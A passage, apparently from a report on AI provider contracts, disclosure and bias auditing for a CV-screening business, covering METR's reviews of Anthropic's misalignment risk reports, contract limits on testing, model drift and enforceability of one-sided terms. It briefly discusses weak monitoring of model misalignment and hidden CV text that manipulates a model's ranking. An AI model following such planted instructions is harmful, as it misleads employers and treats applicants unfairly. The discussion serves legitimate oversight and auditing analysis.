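This is a single case, and the researchers could not establish exactly which kind of model the service used. But it is a good example of a failure that had little to do with secrecy, because someone could have explained the Arabic and Nepali limits in two sentences without revealing how the model worked. The CV-screening company could make the same mistake with employers if it advertised support for 20 languages but had tested its rankings in only three.

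### How withheld evidence changed METR's assessment

Even an expert can reach a different view after seeing what a provider has left out of its public documents. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

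The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They had less confidence in its safeguards and alignment training, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

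The withheld examples thus changed the reviewers' view of a safeguard, but the reviewers still agreed that the risk was low. The reason the risk is low can matter a great deal when a provider releases a new version. If it is low because the model cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. A customer that believed monitoring kept the risk low might upgrade without worrying.

METR found another difference between the public and private versions when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators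 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public wording could easily have thought they were further below it.

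Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

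Outside review may also improve the public document. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to reflect the later one.

METR was not investigating bias in hiring, so none of this shows that Anthropic has withheld evidence of it. But the CV-screening company gets only the public version of the risk report, and METR's experience suggests that the company should not treat the safeguards described there as independently confirmed. The company would learn more from a reviewer who had seen the full evidence and could say which conclusions depended on it.

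### Showing confidential information to an auditor or regulator

If a provider shares its bias tests with the CV-screening company in confidence, the company needs to know who else may see them. Both contracts treat information as confidential if a party has labelled it confidential or if the recipient should reasonably understand that it is. A bias report sent privately would probably qualify even without a label.

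The company may use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Evaluating outputs is one of those obligations, so using the report to design better tests should be allowed, but sharing it with others is harder to justify.

| Who wants to see the report | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers | Allowed if they need it and are bound to confidentiality | Same |
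| An auditor hired by the company | Probably allowed as an adviser, on the same conditions | Probably allowed as a contractor, on the same conditions |
| An auditor hired by an employer | Needs Anthropic's permission | Needs OpenAI's permission |
| An employer buying the software | Needs Anthropic's permission | Needs OpenAI's permission |
| A regulator with a legal power to demand it | Allowed to the extent the law requires | Same |
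| A regulator the company approaches on its own initiative | Doubtful unless the law requires a report | Same |

New York, for example, makes the employer legally responsible for having a bias audit, so the employer may well hire the auditor. That auditor does not work for the CV-screening company and is on neither list of permitted recipients, even if it signs a confidentiality agreement. The company should ask the provider for permission early enough before an audit to gather other evidence if the provider refuses.

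A regulator's legal demand overrides the company's duty of confidentiality, but the company still has obligations to the provider. OpenAI requires the company to make reasonable efforts to notify it before disclosure, where the law permits. Anthropic requires the company to notify it promptly, unless expressly prohibited, and to cooperate fully with its efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. A company under investigation for discriminatory rankings could therefore have to help Anthropic resist a request that the company would rather answer in full.

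Voluntary disclosure is riskier because the company may not be able to cite a law that requires it, for example if it wants to discuss a worrying result in the provider's report informally with an authority. The AI Act will help once its high-risk duties apply, because the company will then have to inform authorities about certain risks and serious incidents. Until then, it would be safer for the company to describe its own findings and leave out the provider's report. OpenAI can seek a court order against a breach of confidentiality.

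These restrictions normally don't apply to the company's own tests. Both contracts treat inputs and outputs as the customer's information, and their confidentiality terms exclude what a recipient develops independently. If the company finds that the model gives German applicants lower scores, it can tell employers and the authorities, as long as it did not use the provider's confidential material in reaching that finding. This gives the company another good reason to do its own testing and to keep the records separate from anything the provider has supplied.

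Under OpenAI's publicity clause, neither side may make any public statement about their relationship without written permission. A company's public bias report might break this clause if it named OpenAI as the supplier, though the company could publish the same figures without the name. Anthropic's publicity clause has no such restriction.

Anthropic can ask the company to destroy confidential information, except for copies that the law requires it to keep. That exception should protect any report included in the technical documentation kept for ten years. OpenAI's terms for US government customers, which matter for public employers, recognise that freedom of information law may require an agency to release documents marked confidential, but the agency must first give OpenAI a reasonable chance to review the request and object.

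### Why providers withhold information

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason providers withhold information. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of training data and methods can be valuable to a competitor, and a provider cannot make them secret again after a leak.

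Confidentiality agreements help when few people need the information. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret. Sharing it with 20 auditors would carry about a 2% chance of a leak, while sharing it with 5,000 customers would make a leak almost certain. A provider might therefore reasonably give METR access that it refuses to ordinary customers.

The argument is much weaker for test results. A competitor could not rebuild a model from knowing that it scores CVs in Polish lower than equivalent CVs in English. Such a result might embarrass the provider or cost it sales without being a valuable technical secret. Providers already publish many unfavourable results in system cards, so they evidently accept some of this harm.

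Disclosure could also help people misuse a model. If a provider published the exact hidden text that pushes a CV to the top of a ranking, applicants could copy it. Telling customers privately is safer, though someone could open an API account and pose as a recruitment company. The provider could reduce the risk by checking who its customers are, fixing the weakness before releasing the details, or sending customers a filter that detects the attack without explaining how to carry it out. Security researchers have long taken a similar approach, telling a software maker about a flaw and delaying publication until the maker has had time to fix it.

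Providers also don't know what every customer is building, and they can't test their models on every kind of vacancy in every language. Confidentiality does not solve that problem. But Anthropic already knows that some customers use Claude to rank applicants, so it could run a general bias test for that use and share the results with all of them. It could also tell customers which uses it has not tested.

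Confidential disclosure would therefore solve only part of the problem, and the right way to disclose information depends on what it is. An independent reviewer could inspect sensitive training data and publish a conclusion. A provider could privately share details of an attack with customers who have a verified need. Known limits, error rates and a list of untested uses rarely need to be confidential, and a provider could publish them in a form that the CV-screening company can pass on to employers and their auditors.

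## Testing a model, and how long the results stay true

The CV-screening company has to test the model to learn much of what its provider does not publish. Both main contracts make the company responsible for evaluating outputs, so they must allow some tests. But both also restrict what customers may do with the model, and neither makes an exception for safety testing. A provider might grant one in another document, such as the rules of a research programme, so the company should look there and ask the provider before running a test that the contract might prohibit.

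### What the contracts let a company test

Four bans in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement affect testing. Customers may not reverse engineer the service, which includes copying the model through its answers or trying to discover its underlying components. They may extract data only in the ways the service permits, and they may not use outputs to develop competing models. They also may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", a ban that OpenAI's November 2023 business terms did not include.

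Anthropic's June 2025 terms are shorter. They forbid customers from building a competing product, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or supporting anyone else's attempt to do any of these. They don't define reverse engineering or mention safeguards, but customers must also follow the usage policy, which can add restrictions.

| Test of the CV software | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, June 2025 |
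|---|---|---|
| Compare rankings with recruiters' judgements | Allowed | Allowed |
| Submit invented CVs that differ only in the name | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remove one attribute at a time and record the score | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Train a tool on outputs to flag odd rankings | Allowed for internal use | Probably allowed if it does not compete with Anthropic |
| Check whether hidden text on a CV changes its rank | Unclear | Unclear |
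| Reconstruct the training data or the model | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Defeat safeguards to see what the model will produce | Forbidden | Depends on the usage policy |

The company can safely run ordinary bias tests because it could not evaluate outputs without them. The difficulty starts when a test reveals how the model works. A few hundred altered CVs show how the software treats a missing degree, but with millions the company could train a model that reproduces the scores, and OpenAI would have good grounds to call that extraction. OpenAI lets customers train a classifier on outputs but not distribute or sell it, so the company could use its flagging tool internally but not supply it to employers.

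The hidden-text test is the most awkward case. The company wants to protect the ranking and asks the model for nothing dangerous. But if the provider has trained the model to ignore instructions inside documents, a test that gets the model to follow them has arguably bypassed a protective measure. The AI Act will require the software to resist this kind of attack, so the company has a strong reason to run the test, but it should get the provider's written permission first.

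An outside auditor has to respect the same limits. OpenAI also forbids customers to transfer API keys, the codes that give software access to an account, to third parties, so the company being audited should not give its key to the auditor. The auditor can instead submit CVs through the company's software or open a separate account. Invented CVs are better for tests that might break the restrictions, because OpenAI may keep inputs and outputs that did so, although it normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end.

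Independent researchers are in a weaker position than customers. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They started with a list of every clause in Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, then compared the other providers' terms with it and added any clauses that were missing. All five providers prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its guardrails.

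Davidson and colleagues concluded from this that the terms would prohibit *red-teaming* (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), even by independent researchers. They found it less clear whether the terms allowed benchmarking, and thought that companies building their own AI might struggle to fit it within them. They also noted that organisations were already trying out AI in job interviews, while the terms of some models prevented academics from testing that use. OpenAI, for example, banned inferring people's emotions at work and classifying people by personal traits.

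This is the researchers' own reading, and they did not interview anyone whose work a provider had stopped. It is convincing for attacks on safeguards, because OpenAI's ban has no exception for good intentions. It is less convincing for a customer's routine tests, because the customer can point to its duty to evaluate outputs. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. The addendum would help the CV-screening company only if it also covered businesses and the auditors they hire.

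### How a tested model changes

Even a permitted test describes a model only as it was served that day. A provider can change how it serves a model while keeping the same name and weights, for example by altering the hardware, the safety filters or the default settings. OpenAI warns developers that it may update its server configuration a few times a year. Facchini found in Anthropic's documentation that the company put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In the CV software, a new filter could start blocking former soldiers' CVs because they mention weapons.

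A provider can also redirect a name to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four of the six firms whose documents Facchini examined offer *aliases*, general names that point to newer versions over time. Mistral warns that changes can affect users of an alias without notice. The company's engineers would see the same name in their code as before.

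Retirement is at least easy to notice, because calls to the model fail. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on 14 January 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working when the original does.

Recruiters who use ChatGPT directly can lose a model much sooner. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

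### The same audit a year later

To see how much such changes matter, Facchini ran the same bias test on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and on 18 and 19 October 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, in 2026, Anthropic. In each of the 248,400 calls, Facchini asked a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university.

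Each founder's name signalled a gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology an ordinary one. There were three names for each combination of gender and origin, and pairing each name with each university made 216 founder profiles. A model judged each profile 25 times, so one run on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

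Facchini expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size (d) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would receive more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time.

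A year later, Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with an identical prompt, and the gap was €12,966 (d = 0.37). The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names, previously d = 0.30, disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China rather than the United States shrank from 0.24 to 0.10.

Facchini tested nine such effects. A joint test of whether the overall pattern had changed was significant (p = 0.005), so a difference this large would appear only about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. But no single effect was significant under a stricter test. That test treats the 36 founder names, not the 5,400 calls, as independent observations, because a model may react to one particular name. It also corrects for testing nine effects at once, since one could look significant by luck. The fall in the elite effect had a p-value of 0.084 before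 the correction and 0.585 after it. The study therefore provides good evidence that the pattern changed but much weaker evidence about which effects did.

The October run helps rule out ordinary noise. The elite effect was 0.38 in that run, so it had moved about ten times as far over the year as over the following five weeks. The gender effect moved no further over the year than over the five weeks. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or substituted another one, and the 2025 records do not show which model answered.

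GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could test again. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the study, had withdrawn the model from its standard service on 14 May.

All four successors showed a different pattern of effects from the models they replaced. The change was most striking at DeepSeek, where the old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

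A larger d doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap in euros. Between Mistral's old model and its new one, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, although the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691. This happened because the new model's amounts varied much less.

The direction of the elite effect was far more stable than its size. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches and found the effect in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to a whole class of models and persists when they are replaced, but that an audit result stops applying once the model it describes is replaced.

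That conclusion is plausible, but three of the four comparisons between old and new models also span a year, so something else may explain part of the difference. Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. A preference for elite universities is not necessarily unfair, and findings about investing may not apply to hiring.

Facchini repeated each 2026 run at most once, so some results are hard to interpret. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name, and the study cannot show whether the model changed or its results normally vary that much. In either case, a single test is weak evidence of how the model will behave later.

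### Notice periods and the contracts behind them

On 29 October 2026, Facchini also reviewed the public documentation, policies and terms of the five providers and Together AI, and sorted 43 passages by topic. One person sorted them with help from a language model, and no second reader checked the categories. The table shows the results, with GPT-5's notice added from OpenAI's list.

| Company | Notice stated in the documentation | Notice given in practice | What the contract provides |
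|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5: 6 months | Email and a right to leave if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 | 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends the whole contract without cause |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months | Google may discontinue any API at any time |
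| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not generally available | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months | "Reasonable" notice before discontinuing, with no number of days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirected names | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date published, but no notice date | No promise of stability unless an order form contains one |

None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or sets a notice period for changing it. The periods in the second column come from documentation that each company can edit. OpenAI has already added image models to the three-month category in *Deprecations*, which covered only specialised variants in an earlier copy. In June 2026, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would retire the image model GPT Image 1.5, but in November it gave only three months' notice for its successor, GPT Image 2.

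Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the notice actually given in only two cases, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. In both, the provider gave three months instead of six. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not say whether either applied to GPT-4.1. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1.

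A customer might have a better legal argument than the table suggests. Read literally, OpenAI's promise that its services will materially match their documentation covers the page with the six-month notice period. OpenAI could reply that the promise concerns how the service works, not how long a model stays available, and that the safety exception applied. Even if the customer won, the liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses would still apply.

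The agreement's right to terminate is not much help either. After OpenAI announces an update that materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must then give 30 days' notice. The CV-screening company could hardly choose and test a replacement in a week. The clause may not apply if OpenAI retires one model and offers a better one, because the service as a whole has lost no functionality.

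The notice period can also depend on where a company buys the model. In mid-2025, Microsoft promised customers who used OpenAI's generally available models through its cloud that it would keep each model available for at least 365 days after launch, but promised only 60 days' notice before retiring it. A company that adopted a model at launch would therefore have at least a year to use it, while one that adopted it ten months later could have to replace it within three months.

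### A yearly bias audit of the CV software

Suppose an independent auditor tests the CV software on 1 October 2026, while it runs on GPT-4.1, and a New York employer relies on the result for the year that Local Law 144 allows. OpenAI announces the model's retirement on 14 October and shuts it down on 14 January 2027. For the remaining eight and a half months, the published figures describe a model that the software can no longer use. The employer's audit is still less than a year old, but a rejected applicant could argue that the auditor tested a different tool.

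A change in serving would be harder to spot. Suppose the audit found that women's impact ratio was 0.82. If the software scored equal numbers of men and women and the scores followed a bell curve, that ratio would correspond to a d of about 0.25 in men's favour. If that gap grew by 0.10, as much as GPT-4.1's elite effect shrank in Facchini's study, the ratio would drop to about 0.76. Neither the employer nor the applicants could detect the drop from the published summary.

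This is only a possibility. In that study, GPT-4.1's gender effect favoured women and barely changed. But the advantage for women rose from 0.19 to 0.54 between DeepSeek's old and new models, so a gender result from one model may not hold for its replacement.

The audit's formula counts how many people in each group score above the median, but a recruiter with 600 applications may invite only the top 20. A new model could leave those counts unchanged and still put far fewer women in the top 20, much as DeepSeek's bias moved from the amounts to the funding decision. The company should therefore also measure how many people from each group reach the top 20, even though New York doesn't require it.

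### Making test results last longer

A *pinned version* is a fixed version of a model that the company requests by its exact name. Pinning prevents the unexpected switch to a new model that can happen with an alias, and it requires little more than using the right name in the code. Four of the six firms in Facchini's review offer pinned versions, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will not change. That promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In Facchini's study, GPT-4.1's results changed even though the version was pinned.

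Pinning a version also does not stop the provider from retiring it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that lets a customer keep using a model after its shutdown date. If the company can afford it, this could keep the CV software on the same model until its next audit. But a company that stays on an old version also keeps that version's weaknesses. If the provider has corrected a bias in the newer model, the pinned software will keep producing unfair rankings, even though its test results remain accurate.

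The company can detect more changes if every response comes with a *version record*. OpenAI has supplied one called a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. Microsoft recommends using it to monitor backend changes. The code also changes when the company alters its own request settings, so the company has to log those too.

A fingerprint can change even when the model hasn't. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports two different codes in four calls to the same model, though the models were early ones. A model name can also stay the same when results change. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in both of Facchini's runs, although the results differed sharply. A changed record is therefore a reason to test again, but the model may have changed even if the record hasn't. The records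 are still worth keeping for disputes over past rankings.

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a model's retirement or redirects a model name, or when a fingerprint changes. This is better than a fixed yearly audit, but it misses changes that produce none of these signs, so the CV-screening company also needs to run a regular test. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the gender effect. At 24 cents per CV, each run would cost the company about $1,300. Monthly runs would add about 13% to its annual bill from the provider.

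That figure assumes the calls are independent. If the model reacts to particular names, the company needs more names, not just more repetitions. It should also store its test CVs and prompts outside the provider's tools so it can rerun the same test. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its testing tool, Evals, and advised customers to move to another product.

Re-testing helps only if the company has time to act on the results. Suppose it needs two weeks for its own tests of a new model, four weeks for an independent audit, and another four for employers to review and publish the findings. The three months that OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 would be enough. Anthropic's 60 days would be ten days too short, and Together AI's three days for redirected names would be too short even for the company's own tests. The old and new models must also both remain available during the tests, so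 that the company can compare them on the same CVs.

A provider can shorten a notice period that appears only in its documentation by editing a web page. Putting the period in the contract would prevent this. It would be most useful if it covered redirected model names and significant changes to serving as well as retirement. Providers can fairly object to a long period, since old models occupy computers that could run newer ones. Six months seems reasonable for an ordinary retirement, because OpenAI and Mistral already promise that much in their documentation.

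Urgent safety fixes need different treatment. A provider that discovers its model helps people build weapons should not have to wait six months before adding a filter. The contract could let the provider act immediately if it tells customers the same day which models it changed and what kind of change it made. The CV-screening company could then pause automatic ranking and run its test CVs to find out whether the fix had affected applicants.

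## Whether contract law protects a business from one-sided terms

The CV-screening company can get a longer notice period only if the provider agrees, and a company of 40 people usually has to take the contract as written. Contract law lets a judge or arbitrator refuse to enforce the harshest clauses, but less often than a small business might expect. Anthropic's liability cap would probably be enforceable after an ordinary failure under both Californian and Irish law, the two that can govern its standard contract. British and German law protect business customers better, but they will rarely apply to this contract.

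### Arguments against enforcing unread terms

In a 1943 article, the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler made the classic objection that freedom of contract lets a large firm write the rules and leaves its customers free only to accept them. They cannot shop around if the firm has a monopoly or all its competitors use the same clauses. In *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), Hillman and Rachlinski credit Kessler's article with the model later scholars adopted, in which an agent hands a hurried customer a long printed form and has no authority to change it.

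Helveston and Jacobs explain that American law still requires unequal power for a contract to count as a contract of adhesion, and for a court to apply *unconscionability*, the doctrine that lets it refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term.

Karl Llewellyn argued that people who sign a contract without reading it agree specifically to the few terms they bargained over, such as the price, and generally to the rest, provided it is reasonable. In a passage quoted in *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995), he wrote that unread fine print "has no business to cut under the reasonable meaning of those dickered terms". On this view, the CV-screening company has accepted an ordinary limit on damages, but arguably not a disclaimer so broad that the provider could charge for a model that cannot read CVs.

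Todd Rakoff went further in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1983). As he restated the proposal in a later article, *The law and sociology of boilerplate*, courts should presume that "invisible" terms are unenforceable unless the firm that drafted them can justify them. These are terms that customers neither bargain over nor compare when they shop, even in markets where firms compete on price. If the firm cannot justify the terms, the ordinary rules of contract law should apply instead. Rakoff acknowledges that this has never been the law, and limits the proposal roughly to consumers.

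Margaret Radin is more concerned about lost rights. If millions of customers accept a clause that takes away their right to sue, the company has in effect repealed a protection that legislators or courts created. Newman and Sawicki quote her warning of "mass governance by information that we do not see and cannot manage".

### Arguments for enforcing them

Standard terms can benefit both sides. Hillman and Rachlinski give the example of a warranty that covers manufacturing defects but not poor maintenance. The manufacturer is best placed to prevent defects, and the customer is best placed to maintain the product, so dividing the risk this way keeps the price down. If courts refused to enforce the division, prices would rise. Similar terms across an industry can be a sign of healthy competition, because firms that face the same risks have reason to divide them similarly.

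Not every customer has to read the terms for competition to improve them. If a few careful buyers compare terms and leave when they are bad, a competitive firm may have to improve its terms for everyone to keep those buyers. Economists call these buyers an informed minority. Firms also have reputations to protect. Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argue that a firm may write harsh terms only to resist unreasonable complaints, while treating reasonable customers better than the contract requires.

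Rakoff replies that nothing ensures that this generosity matches what customers are owed. A firm worried about its reputation will respond to customers who can damage it, even if they don't have the best claims, while everyone else has to ask for a favour.

### How well these arguments fit model contracts

Kessler's account only partly fits this market. No provider has a monopoly, and the CV-screening company could choose among several American, European and Chinese models. The contracts also differ. For example, the customer's indemnity is narrower in Anthropic's terms than in OpenAI's. However, in their standard terms, neither provider promises fair rankings or a warning about known bias, so the company cannot get these by switching between them.

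A business also has more reason than a consumer to read the terms. In a large study cited by Newman and Sawicki, only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the linked terms. Macneil (1984) thought nobody could honestly expect consumers to read such long documents. It is fair to expect more from a company that spends $120,000 a year on the model and bases its main product on it. Even so, Hillman and Rachlinski think much of their analysis could apply to small businesses.

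The informed minority is a weak protection here. Hillman and Rachlinski point out that it works only if the firm cannot easily identify the careful buyers and treat them separately. Model providers can do this by negotiating a separate agreement with a bank or government department that objects to the standard terms, while leaving everyone else's unchanged. OpenAI, for example, has given US government customers better terms than its standard ones. The buyers with the most legal resources therefore do little to improve the terms that the CV-screening company accepts.

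The defence based on price has a different weakness. Customers can accept a lower price in return for bearing a risk only if they have some idea how large the risk is. Hillman and Rachlinski describe a software company that could fix a security bug for less than the cost of the harm it causes, but instead uses its terms to make customers bear that harm. The customers do not realise how serious the risk is, so the product costs them more than they think. A bias that the provider has found but not disclosed creates much the same problem. The CV-screening company can compare providers' prices per word, but not the defects that only the providers know about.

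The argument from reputation has the same weakness, because a hidden defect does not damage a provider's reputation. These defences therefore do little to justify a liability cap that protects a provider that knew about a defect and did not disclose it.

### What studies of consumer terms show about business contracts

Most research on these contracts concerns the terms that ordinary users accept. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Edwards and co-authors of 13 providers' terms, using data from early 2023. The terms made users bear the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally. Edwards and co-authors thought that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's videos.

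That comparison is unconvincing, because a video site stores what its users made, while a model produces the answer. In the CV software, the company writes the instructions and the applicant supplies the CV, but the provider's model produces the score. Both firms have some control over the result, so neither is only passing on someone else's content. The 2023 finding is also partly out of date for businesses, since OpenAI and Anthropic now accept some copyright risk for their API customers.

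Pandit and colleagues examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, and a colleague experienced in legal terms helped settle any differences. None of the six providers promised any level of accuracy or performance. All six made users responsible for outputs without explaining how users could control them.

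Pandit and colleagues then compared the terms with the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a supplier change a service without a valid reason or limit customers' rights when the supplier performs badly. The researchers concluded that the terms they studied were "potentially unfair", but no court has ruled on the question.

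That legal conclusion does not extend to the CV-screening company, because the directive protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Some of the factual findings do apply, since businesses also get no promise of accuracy and are responsible for outputs from a model they cannot inspect. A business can do more about these problems than a consumer, because it can test the model and read its system card. The finding that most providers train on users' content does not apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts, which restrict such training.

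Mistral's terms prohibited customers, whether businesses or consumers, from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. This restriction matters more for a business than for a consumer. A recruitment company bound by such a clause could not safely approach a regulator about an early, uncertain sign of discrimination. Mistral has since updated some of its documents, so the company would need to check the current wording.

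### Californian law

A California court can refuse to enforce a clause that was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. It considers both how the customer came to accept the clause and how harsh the clause is. Strong evidence on one point can make up for weaker evidence on the other, but the customer needs some evidence of both.

The CV-screening company can show that it had no chance to negotiate, although the provider will reply that the company could have gone elsewhere. It is harder to prove that the terms are harsh, because businesses routinely cap their liability to each other, and California's commercial code expressly allows them to exclude consequential losses in many transactions. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California appeal court upheld such an exclusion in a contract for a study of food disinfection equipment.

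Business customers sometimes win. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), another appeal court refused to enforce a large manufacturer's warranty disclaimer and its exclusion of consequential losses against a small farming company. The manufacturer had sold the farm unsuitable equipment and was the only one reasonably able to prevent the loss. The CV-screening company could make a similar argument about a hidden bias. But courts assess unconscionability as of the date of the contract, so the argument would depend heavily on whether the provider knew about the bias by then.

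The company has a different argument under section 1668 of the Civil Code, which invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury to another's person or property, or violation of law. In 2025, the state's Supreme Court decided that this rule also applies to clauses that only limit damages.

The plaintiff, New England Country Foods, had sold its barbecue sauce to the supermarket chain Trader Joe's since 1999, and later hired VanLaw to make it. New England alleged that VanLaw had secretly promised to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. It sought $6 million, but its contract with VanLaw excluded lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue from the product. A federal court dismissed the claim because of these limits, and the appeals court asked California's Supreme Court whether they were valid.

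The California Supreme Court unanimously held in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025) that parties cannot limit damages for wilful injury, even in a contract negotiated between businesses. Justice Liu wrote that legislators did not intend to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". The court did not decide whether VanLaw had done what New England Country Foods alleged.

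However, section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The customer must show that the supplier also violated a separate legal duty, such as the duty not to commit fraud. Under the *economic loss rule*, a customer generally cannot sue for negligence or fraud over a broken promise without showing harm beyond the breach itself.

For the CV-screening company's loss of $3.4 million, the outcome would therefore depend on what the provider did:

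- If Anthropic supplied a biased model without knowing it, the cap would probably stand. A court can strike out a limit on liability for ordinary negligence if the service affects the public interest. This rule has helped hospital patients and tenants, but a company buying recruitment technology is a less obvious candidate.
- If Anthropic departed extremely far from ordinary care, the cap would probably fall, because Californian courts generally do not enforce agreements that remove liability for gross negligence. However, the company would still have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care to prevent a purely financial loss.
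- If Anthropic told customers that its tests had found no bias when it knew they had, the company could claim fraud. The cap would not protect Anthropic from that claim.

Liu cites an older case that resembles the last of these. A seller marketed tomato seeds as early-maturing even though it knew some were not, and the buyers lost half a field of tomatoes. The appeal court said a clause limiting damages to the price of the seeds would have been void.

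The company might also argue that the provider violated a discrimination statute. Section 1668 covers both wilful and negligent violations of law, and a California court has struck out a clause that excluded all damages for a statutory violation. That court did not decide whether a partial limit could be enforceable, so it is unclear whether a $120,000 cap would be. The company would also need its own right to claim under the statute, because the applicants were the ones who suffered the discrimination.

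Even a reasonable argument may not be worth pursuing. If arbitration cost the company $300,000 and gave it a 10% chance of recovering the $3.28 million above the cap, the expected recovery would be $328,000, only $28,000 more than the cost. A small company that had just compensated hundreds of applicants might not have the money to arbitrate.

### Irish law

European customers, including those in the UK, contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law. Ireland's general rules on unfair terms, in the Consumer Rights Act 2022, protect only consumers. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 requires suppliers of services to use due skill, care and diligence, but it lets them exclude that duty in a contract with another business without showing that the exclusion is fair. Anthropic's terms appear to exclude the duty by disclaiming every implied warranty "arising from statute".

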